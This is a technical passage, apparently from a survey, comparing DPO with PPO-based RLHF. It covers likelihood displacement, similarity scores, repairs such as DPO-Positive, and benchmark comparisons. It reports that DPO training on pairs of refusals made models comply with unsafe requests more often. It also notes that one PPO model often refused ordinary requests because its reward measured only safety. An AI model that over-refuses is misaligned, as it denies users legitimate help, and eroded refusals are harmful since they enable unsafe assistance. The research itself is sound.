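| Policy | y_w | y_l | y₃ | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.693 |
| Preferred answer rises | 0.73 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.585 |
| Both answers fall | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 0.585 |

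Either policy could be the RLHF optimum if people choose y_w over y_l 56% of the time. The policy that raises the probability of y_w is optimal if people also choose y_w over y₃ 51.5% of the time, and the one that lowers it is optimal if they choose y₃ over y_w 55% of the time. We can't tell which is the case from labels that compare only y_w and y_l.

The earlier counterexample with an unseen answer showed that the DPO loss permits such policies. Displacement concerns whether gradient training moves towards them, and it can do so long before the loss reaches its minimum. The effect can also remain at the minimum. Gopalan and colleagues' one-parameter policy makes the best answer less likely at the exact minimum of the loss, which is why they contrast their work with studies of single gradient steps.

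### RLHF can lower it too

DPO can lower the preferred answer's probability and still match RLHF. In the derivation's three-answer example, the RLHF optimum lowers the probability of A even though most people prefer A to B. If developers draw pairs of different answers from the example's reference policy, the preferred answers' average log-probability is 0.20 lower at the β = 0.5 optimum than before training.

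When both answers in each pair are sampled from the reference policy, the average change in log-probability across preferred and dispreferred answers together is −KL(π_ref‖π). This is never positive, whichever method trained the policy π. The preferred answers therefore lose log-probability on average whenever KL(π_ref‖π) exceeds half the average increase in the log-probability margin between the two answers.

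Song and colleagues discuss an earlier explanation, which assumes that supervised fine-tuning makes the reference policy produce answers just like the preferred ones in the data. The average change in the preferred answers' log-probability is then −KL(π_ref‖π), so any change to the policy's distribution lowers that average. Song and colleagues object that developers more often sample both answers from the reference policy. Razin and colleagues also found displacement in models that had skipped supervised fine-tuning, so fine-tuning can't be the only cause.

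### How similar answers cause displacement

Razin and colleagues trace the effect to how a language model computes probabilities. The network turns the prompt and the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding h. Each token z has a vector W_z, and its score is the inner product of W_z and h. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

When both answers in a preference pair are single tokens, a DPO step moves the hidden state h in the direction W_w − W_l, the difference between the two tokens' output vectors. This changes the score of every token in the vocabulary. Scores rise most for tokens whose vectors point in that direction, and the preferred answer y_w may not be one of them.

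Suppose No is preferred to Never, and the vectors for No, Never and Yes differ only along one direction, where their coordinates are −1, −2 and 1. Never is a stronger refusal than No, so the step from Never to No points towards Yes. Let the starting probabilities be 0.60 for No, 0.10 for Never and 0.30 for Yes. Moving h by one unit in that direction changes them to 0.21, 0.01 and 0.78. The margin between No and Never has grown by 1, which lowers the loss, but the model now usually answers Yes.

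Training also adjusts the token vectors themselves, which helps No. For a single pair, Razin and colleagues show that the rate of change of log π(y_w) is proportional to

(1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l))‖h‖² + (W_w − W̄)·(W_w − W_l),

where W̄ is the average token vector under the current policy. The first term comes from adjusting the token vectors and is never negative. The second comes from moving h, and it can be negative, especially when W_w and W_l are similar. The preferred token becomes less likely when the second term outweighs the first.

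If h stays fixed, only the first term remains and the preferred token can't lose probability. Razin and colleagues use this result against a rival explanation, the squeezing effect. Ren and Sutherland had shown that pushing down an unlikely token moves most of its probability to tokens that are already likely, and suggested that this causes displacement. But they analysed a model with a fixed h, where the upward push on the preferred token always compensates for this effect. Squeezing may still affect where the probability goes in a full network. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on dialogue data, the preferred and dispreferred answers both lost probability while outputs the model was already confident in gained it.

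*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also suggests that similarity between answers may cause displacement. In a simpler test, one gradient step on a single pair made the preferred answer more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, and barely changed the probability of unrelated answers. Answers with related meanings, however, did affect one another.

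### Single-token experiments

To rule out explanations based on long answers or large datasets, Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to agree or disagree with it in one token. After supervised fine-tuning, they ran 100 steps of DPO at β = 0.1. They repeated this with ten different prompts and discarded runs in which the loss ever rose.

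| Model and pair | Largest fall of the preferred token | Largest gains by step 5 | Largest gains by step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 1 billion, No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes, 0.40 | "no" and "No" after a space, 0.40 and 0.44 |
| Gemma, 2 billion, No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | No, 0.82 | No, 0.84 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion, Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Yes, 0.53 | "yes" with and without a space, 0.69 and 0.26 |
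| Llama 3, 8 billion, Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Sure, 0.79 | Sure, 0.86 |

Each fall is the largest drop between any two steps of a run, averaged over the runs, so it can be larger than the overall change from start to finish. In the Gemma row and the last Llama row, the preferred token still finished far above its starting probability. In the Llama run with Yes over No, the probability moved to other spellings of "Yes", which is harmless.

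The OLMo result is the clearest case of harm. After five steps, the probability of Yes had risen by 0.40 on average, although the model was being trained only to prefer one negative answer to another. By step 25 this gain had disappeared, and nearly all the probability was on "no" preceded by a space. The harm was temporary, but an ordinary training run passes over each pair only once or a few times and may stop while the harm is still present. Replacing DPO with IPO gave similar results for OLMo, with Yes and Sure again gaining probability at the expense of No.

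### A similarity score for longer answers

For answers of many tokens, Razin and colleagues derive a score from the hidden embeddings. Let H_w be the sum of the hidden embeddings at every position of the preferred answer and H_l the same sum for the dispreferred one. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score is

H_w·H_l − ‖H_w‖².

A higher score should mean a larger fall in the preferred answer's log-probability. The derivation treats every hidden embedding as a free parameter and replaces a set of varying coefficients with 1. In the models examined, about 69% of these coefficients were positive, so the score is an approximation that needs testing.

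They ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by this score and trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The preferred answers gained log-probability in the lowest-scoring group and lost progressively more in the higher-scoring groups. Two simpler measures, the number of edits between the answers and the similarity of their final hidden embeddings, didn't predict these decreases.

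The score depends on length as well as meaning. If every hidden embedding were the same unit vector, a 100-token preferred answer and a 200-token dispreferred one would score 100 × 200 − 100² = 10,000. Swapping them would give −20,000. Razin and colleagues therefore filter data using a version of the score that averages the hidden embeddings instead of summing them, which would give zero in both cases.

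### Training a model to refuse

In their most important experiment, they tried to train two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests more often. The prompts came from SORRY-Bench, a set of 450 such requests. Each model wrote two answers to every prompt, and a judge model classified each answer as a refusal or not. If only one answer was a refusal, it became the preferred answer. Otherwise, a reward model chose between the two.

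Gemma and Llama already refused most requests, so over 70% of the preference pairs consisted of two refusals. After one pass of DPO over about 370 training prompts, the refusal rate on those prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama. The rates fell similarly on held-out prompts. Training the models to prefer one refusal over another had moved probability to answers that complied.

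Razin and colleagues compared three remedies. The first added a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for the preferred answer. The second replaced the pairs with human-labelled pairs of one refusal and one non-refusal, written by a range of models. The third kept only the 5% of the original pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores.

| Training | Change in preferred log-probability, Gemma | Change in preferred log-probability, Llama | Refusal rate |
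|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −59.2 | −48.1 | Fell sharply |
| DPO with SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | Did not fall |
| DPO on human-labelled pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | Did not fall |
| DPO on filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | Rose more than with the SFT term |

After filtering, the log-probability of the preferred answers still fell by 46 and 28 nats on average, yet the models refused more often. A particular refusal can become far less likely while refusals as a group become more common, because the model has many ways to refuse. So we can't tell from the fall in log-probability alone whether displacement is harmful.

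The filtered set held only about 18 pairs, fewer than one batch of 32, so some of the benefit may come from training less. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but keeping more made refusals fall again. The experiment compares only versions of DPO, so it shows that DPO can do harm here but doesn't show that two-stage RLHF would have avoided it. A reward model trained on pairs of refusals would also learn little about answers that comply.

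### Pairs that differ by a few tokens

In *Smaug* (2024), Pal and others had earlier linked displacement to small differences between answers. Razin and colleagues credit them with showing, in controlled settings, that pairs of answers only a few edits apart can cause displacement. Such pairs are common in mathematics, where a correct and an incorrect solution may differ by one digit.

The DPO gradient can lower the probability of the preferred answer when both answers share a long ending. Suppose two solutions differ in one digit and then continue with the same word. The model gives that word a probability of 0.9 after the correct digit and 0.7 after the wrong one. DPO raises the word's score in the preferred answer in proportion to 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and lowers it in the dispreferred answer in proportion to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the hidden embeddings are nearly the same in both places, the net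 effect is to lower the word's score in both. Over a long shared ending, the preferred answer can therefore lose more log-probability than it gains from the correct digit.

Pal and others' repair, DPO-Positive, subtracts a penalty from the margin inside the loss whenever the preferred answer is less likely than under the reference policy:

−log σ(β[δ of π − δ_ref − λ max(0, log(π_ref(y_w)/π(y_w)))]).

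In the opening example with λ = 5, the policy that halves the probability of y_w has a loss of 0.753, higher than the 0.693 at the start. The policy that raises the probability of y_w still has a loss of 0.585, so it does better under the new loss.

*Rethinking DPO* (2025) considers this only a partial fix. The loss still reaches its minimum when the dispreferred answer has zero probability and the preferred answer has any acceptable probability. The paper also finds that the method can still make answers outside the data more likely.

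The penalty also conflicts with RLHF. When people disagree, each of A, B and C in the derivation's example wins some comparisons, so the penalty applies to all three. Their probabilities must sum to 1, so the only policy that lowers none of them is the reference policy. A very strong penalty would therefore prevent learning, even though the RLHF optimum is far from the reference policy.

### When both probabilities should fall

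Developers sometimes want displacement, as in Song and colleagues' linear example, where the best answer is missing from the data. The three answers y₁, y₂ and y₃ have the features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and both the rewards and the policy's scores depend linearly on these features. With the corrected weights, the rewards are 1, 5.5 and 10. The reference policy gives each answer a probability of one third, and people compare only y₁ with y₂.

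People choose y₂ over y₁ 98.9% of the time. With enough labels, DPO learns the reward gap of 4.5 between them, and learning this gap also places y₃ another 4.5 above y₂. At β = 1, the resulting policy gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ probabilities of 0.01%, 1.1% and 98.9%. This policy is the RLHF optimum, even though the probability of the preferred answer, y₂, has fallen from 33% to 1.1%.

In this policy class, the probability of y₂ is the geometric mean of the other two probabilities, so it can never exceed one third. Any movement away from the uniform reference policy therefore lowers the probability of y₂, whether or not people prefer it. This doesn't depend on choosing a small β.

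The preferred answers also became less likely in Song and colleagues' 100-answer simulation, under online reinforcement learning as well as DPO.

The benefit depends on the features being right. Suppose people would hate y₃, and its reward is −10 because of something the features don't capture. The comparisons of y₁ and y₂ would be the same, and so would the loss, the two log-probabilities at every step and the final policy. The model would therefore still give y₃ 98.9% of the time. RLHF would reach the same result with a reward model restricted to the same features.

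Displacement does harm only when the answers that gain probability are worse than the ones that lose it. The risk is especially high in mathematics and reasoning, where only a few answers are correct. Razin and colleagues suggest that displacement explains several earlier reports of DPO lowering scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. They also note that DPO has often improved results on open-ended instructions, which have many acceptable answers. This suggests that displacement is usually harmless there.

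### Recent repairs

In Razin and colleagues' analysis, an SFT term with weight λ adds λ‖∇log π(y_w)‖² to the rate of change of log π(y_w). This amount is never negative, so the term works against displacement at every step. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained with length-adjusted DPO and an SFT term. The preferred answers' implicit reward stayed between −0.07 and 0.05, while that of the dispreferred answers fell to −14.2. Nearly all of the margin therefore came from the fall in the dispreferred answers' reward. The paper did not test whether the preferred answers would have fallen without the SFT term.

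*ACPO* (2026) instead treats the two answers asymmetrically, so that most of the change is to the dispreferred one. In its tests on models that handle images and text, the preferred answers' implicit reward rose by about 8.5 and then held steady, whereas under DPO it rose briefly and then declined. A decline from a peak is weaker evidence than a fall below the starting value, which Razin and colleagues' definition requires.

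Other work changes the update or the penalty. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) searches for small parameter changes that raise the probability of the preferred answer and lower that of the dispreferred one. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions* replaces the KL penalty with a different measure of distance from the reference policy. If this works, the method solves a different regularised problem, so its optimum may differ from that of RLHF with a KL penalty.

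### What to log during training

A developer checking for displacement should first record the log-probability of each answer separately, relative to the reference policy. A negative implicit reward for y_w means that the preferred answer has become less likely than it was under the reference, which the margin and the loss don't show. Before training, the developer can also compute CHES scores, with one pass of the model over the data, to find pairs likely to cause displacement.

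Neither measure shows where the probability went. For single-token answers, the developer can add up the probabilities of all tokens with the same meaning, which would have distinguished the harmless spelling change in the Llama runs from OLMo's early move to Yes. For longer answers, a practical test is to sample responses to a fixed set of prompts at regular checkpoints and judge them. Tracking the log-probabilities of a few known bad answers outside the training pairs, such as a compliant reply to each unsafe request, also helps, but it can miss compliance in other words. In the refusal experiment, the preferred answers' log-probability fell both in the run that did harm and in the filtered run that helped, and only the sampled answers distinguished the two.

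## DPO and PPO trained for the same task

Most of the evidence so far comes from small constructed examples or from comparisons between versions of DPO. Measuring the gap between DPO and PPO in practice requires training language models with both methods. Such an experiment tests whether the methods are equivalent only if both use the same preference pairs, starting model, reference policy and β, and if the reward model learns from those pairs alone. When PPO gets a better reward signal, the comparison can still help a developer choose a method, but it doesn't test equivalence.

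### Safety training

Xu and colleagues followed their three-answer counterexample with experiments on language models. The clearest uses SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. They merged the labels by preferring the more helpful answer if both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on Alpaca, a general set of instructions, and then trained it with DPO and with PPO at β = 0.1. Two models released with the dataset, neither used in training, scored the results. The helpfulness scores are relative to those of Beaver, a model the dataset's developers had released.

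| Reference policy | Method | Safe answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca | None | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca | DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| Fine-tuned on Alpaca | PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| Also fine-tuned on safe SafeRLHF answers | DPO | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Also fine-tuned on safe SafeRLHF answers | PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

The 44-percentage-point gap in the Alpaca rows is far larger than the gap in any other comparison on fixed preference data discussed here. Xu and colleagues attribute it to the mismatch between the Alpaca model's answers and those in the preference data. Fine-tuning on safe answers from SafeRLHF reduced the mismatch and raised DPO's safety rate by 16 points, but PPO was still 28 points ahead. They conclude that DPO is more sensitive to the mismatch than PPO. The helpfulness scores don't support this, because using the fine-tuned model as the reference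 raised them by 2.6 for DPO and 2.8 for PPO. PPO's safety rate was already too high to improve much.

Changing the preference pairs was more informative. Xu and colleagues first removed the pairs in which both answers were unsafe, then also those in which both were safe.

| Preference pairs | DPO, safe answers | DPO, helpfulness | PPO, safe answers | PPO, helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71.8% | −1.62 | 99.5% | 1.69 |
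| Without unsafe–unsafe pairs | 80.8% | 2.46 | 92.6% | 5.88 |
| Only pairs of one safe and one unsafe answer | 95.8% | −2.86 | 94.9% | −8.04 |

Removing the unsafe–unsafe pairs made DPO safer and PPO less safe. If the two methods were equivalent here, the change should have moved both in the same direction. A plausible explanation is that DPO can fit these pairs by making one unsafe answer more likely than another, without making safe answers more likely. A reward model can learn from the same pairs which features make an answer worse, and PPO can then use it to score answers the policy generates.

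With only the mixed pairs left, DPO scored higher than PPO on both measures. Xu and colleagues report that the PPO model often refused to answer, because its reward model now measured only safety and a refusal is always safe. The numbers in the last row aren't strictly comparable, since the DPO runs in this table used the in-domain reference, while PPO's baseline is the run from the Alpaca reference.

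The paper's main results compare DPO trained on the mixed pairs, which gave 95.8% safe answers, with PPO trained on all the pairs, which gave 99.5%. This makes the two methods seem much closer in safety than they were when trained on the same data.

Xu and colleagues also tried iterative DPO. In each round, the current model wrote new answers, a learned reward model labelled them, and the latest model became the next reference policy. The safety rate was 86.7% after one round and 99.9% after four, slightly above PPO's. Helpfulness stayed near −3, well below PPO's 1.69. Replacing the reference each round also has much the same effect as lowering β, as in the repeated rounds discussed earlier.

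### Dialogue

The second experiment used the same base model and about 170,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, the dialogue dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 compared the two models' answers to 100 prompts, seeing each pair in both orders, and the experimenters counted a tie if its verdict changed. PPO won 42 comparisons and DPO won 30. This is weak evidence that PPO was better, because two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in five. Human judges preferred PPO by a similar margin, 45% to 29%, although they agreed with GPT-4 on only 60% of the comparisons.

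DPO and PPO look even closer when each is compared with the dataset's preferred answers, which DPO beat by 55 to 24 and PPO by 57 to 22. A separate reward model, used only for evaluation, showed a clearer difference, with average scores of 0.532 for the fine-tuned starting model, 0.611 for DPO, 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.718 for PPO. But the evaluation model may share some biases with the reward model that PPO maximised, and DPO never trained against a separate reward model.

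When Xu and colleagues trained on only the helpful-base part of the dataset, DPO's score dropped to 0.544 and PPO's to 0.602. DPO lost nearly all of its improvement over the starting model, and PPO lost more than half. Narrower data hurt both methods, as the theory of coverage predicts.

### Programming

DPO failed completely on CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems. For each problem, the model writes 1,000 programs, ten are chosen using public tests, and the problem counts as solved if any of the ten passes hidden tests. A Code Llama model with 34 billion parameters solved 15.2% of the test problems after supervised fine-tuning, 22.4% after PPO and none after DPO. The DPO model produced many meaningless code fragments.

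This comparison doesn't test the equivalence, because PPO didn't use a reward learned from preference pairs. It rewarded the model's own programs for passing the training problems' tests. On APPS, a similar benchmark, the reward was 10 for passing every test and 0 otherwise. At β = 0.1, that reward raises the optimal margin of a correct program over an incorrect one by 100, so the KL penalty barely constrains the policy. The DPO model was trained on correct and incorrect programs supplied with CodeContests, many of them presumably unlike anything the model would write. Correct programs were also always preferred to incorrect ones, so the DPO loss has no finite target for the margin. If both programs in a pair lost probability to strings outside the data, one would expect meaningless output, but Xu and colleagues didn't measure whether this happened.

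The reward signal can't explain the whole gap, because iterative DPO also used test results to label the model's own programs. The model trained with iterative DPO solved 3.2% of the CodeContests problems, far fewer than the fine-tuned starting model. On introductory APPS problems, with five attempts at each, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 34.2% after iterative DPO, 38.6% after supervised fine-tuning alone and 44.4% after PPO. However, if none of the model's five sampled programs for a problem was correct, the experimenters used a correct solution from the dataset, so the pairs weren't entirely the model's own.

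In Xu and colleagues' table, supervised fine-tuning did slightly better than PPO at all three levels of APPS with the 7-billion-parameter Code Llama. This is an exception to the claim in their abstract that PPO surpassed other methods in every case.

### How much of PPO's lead comes from tuning

PPO did well on code only after Xu and colleagues added three techniques, one at a time. The first rescales advantages, which measure how much better an action turned out than expected. The second increases the batch size from 64 answers to 512. The third slowly moves the reference policy toward the trained policy.

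| | HH-RLHF, reward score | APPS, introductory problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.532 | 38.6% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% |
| With rescaled advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% |
| With larger batches too | 0.716 | 42.3% |
| With a moving reference too | 0.718 | 44.4% |

On APPS, basic PPO halved the model's score, so a developer who tried nothing else would have wrongly concluded that reinforcement learning makes models worse at programming. On HH-RLHF, the techniques made almost no difference, and even basic PPO scored well above DPO's 0.611. Tuning therefore explains much of PPO's success on code but very little of its lead in dialogue. Xu and colleagues tuned DPO less. They tried several batch sizes and values of β, and results changed little for β between 0.05 and 0.2.

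PPO's final scores on HH-RLHF and APPS come from the version with a moving reference, while DPO kept a fixed one. A reference that follows the policy weakens the KL penalty over time, much as a smaller β would, so the two methods were not optimising the same objective even though both had β = 0.1. On HH-RLHF this can't explain much of the difference between their scores, since the moving reference added only 0.002 to PPO's.

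### Five datasets and one starting model

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller gap in a broader comparison, *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They varied the data, the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts separately, starting from Tülu 2, a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. To compare the algorithms, they trained the DPO model and PPO's reward model on the same pairs, about 61,000 from each of four datasets and 20,000 from a fifth. The scores in the table below are averages over six categories of ability, covering eleven benchmarks. The last three columns show PPO's score minus DPO's.

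| Dataset | DPO, average | PPO, average | Coding | Safety | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | +0.6 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −2.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −0.6 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −0.7 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +2.2 |

PPO was ahead on every dataset, by a statistically significant average of 0.7 points. But with both algorithms, training on StackExchange or Chatbot Arena either lowered the starting model's score of 56.8 or barely raised it. PPO's average lead of 2.3 points in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, whose volunteers often preferred toxic answers. PPO followed those preferences less closely than DPO did, which made the model safer but doesn't show that it learned the labels better.

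On HH-RLHF, PPO led DPO by only 0.1 points, although Xu and colleagues had found a clear difference in reward on the same dataset. The two studies used different base models, amounts of data and measures of quality. PPO's advantage may lie mostly in the style of its answers, which affects a reward model's scores but not the results of a knowledge test. That would fit with PPO's 3.4-point lead on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the answers. PPO-trained models were also far more likely to write out their reasoning on mathematical problems, which may explain their better results there.

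The choice of data mattered much more than the algorithm. In the table, DPO's average differs by 6.3 points between the best and worst datasets. Ivison and colleagues also tried a reward model of 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion. When each reward model chose the best of 16 answers, the larger one nearly doubled the improvement over the starting model, from 5.8 points to 10.3. But when used for PPO training, it raised the average only from 62.2 to 62.8, mostly because of grade-school mathematics. Adding unlabelled prompts about mathematics and code didn't improve the average. Training on prompts from the mathematics benchmark's own training set, however, raised accuracy on that benchmark from 46% to 62% with the larger reward model. Unlike DPO, PPO can use such prompts without new preference labels.

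This comparison isn't a clean test of equivalence, for several reasons. Ivison and colleagues tuned each method separately and chose β = 0.01 for DPO and 0.05 for PPO, so the two objectives had different optima. Their PPO code also gave a large negative reward to answers that exceeded the length limit, a penalty that the developers added rather than one learned from the preference pairs. Run-to-run variation may also affect the comparison, because the paper reports both 62.2 and 61.7 for the same PPO setup on UltraFeedback.

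PPO scored higher than DPO but took longer to train. On UltraFeedback, PPO took three days after about ten hours of reward-model training, while DPO took nine hours, though not necessarily on the same number of chips. A version of PPO with larger batches of prompts trained five times faster but scored 61.1, practically the same as DPO's 61.0.

### Does a separate reward model generalise better?

The gap might come from what the two methods learn from the pairs, before any reinforcement learning. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested this by training explicit reward models and DPO policies on the same data, then measuring how often the explicit rewards and the policies' implicit rewards ranked the preferred answer higher in new pairs. They used two Gemma models, with 2 and 7 billion parameters, and a 7-billion-parameter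 Mistral model.

On new pairs from the training distribution, the explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of experiments, about what chance would give. On pairs from other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of experiments. Across five kinds of shift, the implicit reward was 3% less accurate on average and 7% less accurate at worst. The explicit reward model also did better in more controlled tests that changed either the prompts or the answers. In one, the models were trained on comparisons of Reddit summaries and then judged summaries of news articles. In another, the prompts still came from UltraFeedback, but a Llama 3 model wrote the answers.

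These results fit the theory well. The two kinds of reward minimise the same loss on the training pairs but can generalise differently to answers the data doesn't cover.

But a more accurate reward model does not necessarily produce a much better policy. When Ivison and colleagues trained their 13-billion-parameter reward model on more preference data, its RewardBench score rose from 61.0 to 79.8, but the PPO policy trained with it scored slightly lower than before. Lin and colleagues found a modest benefit when they used explicit and implicit rewards to label new answers for iterative DPO. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had a length-controlled win rate of 10.1% on AlpacaEval after ordinary DPO. Two further rounds raised it to 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one.

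Swamy and colleagues investigated why training a reward model and then a policy usually works better in practice than training the policy directly on the labels. This is puzzling because a reward model can only lose information about the labels, and sampling from the policy adds none. To rule out the reinforcement learning algorithm as a cause, they used the DPO loss in both routes when training Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. The offline policy and the reward model started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same pairs. They concluded that neither better regularisation nor a computational benefit from fresh samples can explain the advantage on its own.

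They favour the explanation that judging an answer is often simpler than writing one. Even if the reward model and the policy can express the same functions, training may find a simple rule for judging answers more easily than the complicated policy that follows from it. Reinforcement learning then searches only among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. Their equivalence theorem still holds because it assumes that every optimisation runs to completion.

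### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies mostly replace PPO with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, so it doesn't need PPO's second network to estimate expected rewards. The switch makes comparison with DPO easier, because both methods can learn from the same batch of scored answers.

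Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues at Meta trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model with both DPO and GRPO in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025). An existing reward model scored answers to open-ended instructions, and an automatic checker scored answers to mathematical problems. GRPO used the scores directly, while DPO used them to form pairs of answers, written either before training or by the model as it trained. GPT-4 judged the answers on the table's two benchmarks of open-ended instructions.

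| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 27.3% | 32.0 |
| DPO on answers written beforehand | 53.7% | 53.2% | 39.4 |
| DPO on fresh answers | 58.7% | 83.1% | 62.8 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% | 59.1 |

With fresh answers and the same source of rewards, the DPO loss did at least as well as GRPO. With GPT-4o as a second judge, GRPO scored higher on Arena-Hard and DPO scored higher on AlpacaEval. These results suggest that the loss contributes little to the gap and that the source of the answers matters more. They also suggest that iterative DPO did poorly on code because of how Xu and colleagues ran it, or because the problems were hard, rather than because of the loss. But Lanchantin and colleagues don't test the claim that DPO matches RLHF, since each method trained on different answers and an outside reward model supplied the preferences.

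*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight methods on Qwen 2.5 models, using the same code for all of them. The training problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model answered 58.0% of the test questions correctly after training with a version of GRPO, 54.4% after supervised fine-tuning alone, and 49.1% after DPO. With the 0.5-billion-parameter model, DPO scored slightly higher than GRPO, 34.0% to 32.5%.

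The lead of 8.9 points did not extend to harder problems. On MATH, a set of competition problems, five methods used to train 1.5-billion-parameter models scored within 0.54 points of one another, and GRPO came fourth. Li suggests that much of the difference on GSM8K comes from learning the expected answer format. Before training, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% when the answer format had to match exactly and 62.9% when it didn't.

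Li also tested DPO and 19 alternatives at 1.5 billion parameters, with five runs each. The alternatives included several repairs from earlier sections, such as IPO, conservative DPO, β-DPO and DPO-Positive. None was significantly better than ordinary DPO after a correction for multiple comparisons. The best alternative still led by 4.1 points, which would have been significant without the correction (p = 0.013), so the result doesn't show that the methods perform equally. The test also used only one task, with right and wrong answers, so it provides little evidence about losses designed for cases where people disagree.

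The GRPO runs had no KL penalty, and their rewards came from checking answers, so this comparison doesn't test the equivalence either. It also doesn't show what happens in larger models, because Li ran no reinforcement learning at 3 or 7 billion parameters. The ranking of the other methods changed completely between those sizes, and SimPO, a relative of DPO without a reference policy, went from worst to best. Neither Li nor Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model above 8 billion parameters, so their results may not hold for the much larger models that developers now release.

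### Which comparisons test the equivalence

Only the experiments that give both methods the same preference pairs bear on the matching claim. The table shows what else differed in each.

| Comparison | Same preference pairs | Other differences | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, SafeRLHF | Yes | PPO's reference probably moved | PPO 99.5% safe, DPO 55.4% |
| Xu and colleagues, HH-RLHF | Yes | PPO's reference moved | PPO preferred, 42 to 30 |
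| Ivison and colleagues | Yes | Different β, length penalty for PPO | PPO ahead by 0.7 points |
| Lin and colleagues | Yes | Compares rewards, not policies | Equal on similar pairs, explicit reward better on others |
| Xu and colleagues, CodeContests | No | PPO learned from test results | PPO 22.4%, DPO 0% |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | No | Rewards from outside the pairs | GRPO and DPO on fresh answers similar |
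| Li, 1.5 billion parameters | No | No KL penalty for GRPO | GRPO ahead by 8.9 points |

On full datasets with fixed pairs, PPO always outperformed DPO, as it did in Song and colleagues' summarization runs. Its lead varied greatly. It was smallest for a strong starting model on general benchmarks, and largest when the reference policy's answers were unlike those in the preference data.

None of these experiments isolates a failure of the derivation, because a benchmark score doesn't show whether a policy learned a different reward or only moved further from the reference. To separate the two, experimenters would have to keep the reference fixed, run both methods at several values of β, and plot the true reward against the KL divergence from the reference. If DPO's curve lay below PPO's at every KL divergence, the gap would have to come from what each method learned or how well it optimised,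 and no choice of β would close it.

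## Training on the model's own fresh answers

If DPO falls behind PPO because its preference pairs lack the answers that the policy learns to give during training, a developer can keep collecting new pairs from the policy without changing the loss.

### From offline to online DPO

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual procedure. The current policy writes several answers to each prompt, and a reward model scores them. The highest-scoring answer becomes y_w and the lowest-scoring one y_l. The developer takes a DPO step on these pairs, and the updated policy writes the next batch. A person, an AI judge or a program that checks mathematical answers can replace the reward model.

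The variants differ in how many updates the developer makes before refreshing the model that writes the answers. Online DPO refreshes it after every update, and offline DPO never does. Iterative DPO refreshes it after training on a whole dataset, then uses it to write the next one. Semi-online DPO refreshes it more often than iterative DPO but less often than online DPO, and Lanchantin and colleagues tried refreshing every 5, 10 or 100 updates.

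In the earlier three-answer example, the policy (0.1, 0, 0.9) gives the unjudged answer y₃ 90% of the time. Training on fresh answers from this policy improves coverage of y₃. If y₃ has a reference probability of 10⁻⁶, only one in a million pairs sampled from the reference policy compares it with y₁, but 18% of pairs sampled from the trained policy do. If the labeller prefers y₁, the next updates bring the probability of y₃ back down.

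Online DPO loses much of DPO's simplicity because it needs a labeller and generates text throughout training. It still doesn't need PPO's second network for estimating expected rewards. Lanchantin and colleagues used 32 GPUs for training and at least 8 more for generation. They point out that each DPO step needs only two answers per prompt, which takes less memory than GRPO's larger groups. With a larger s, the model can also write all the answers for the next s updates in parallel.

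Generation is expensive for agents that carry out long research tasks, so *OffSeeker* (2026) samples from the fine-tuned model in only one round. It pairs the two best attempts at each task with the two worst and trains offline on about 21,000 such pairs.

### Rival explanations for the advantage

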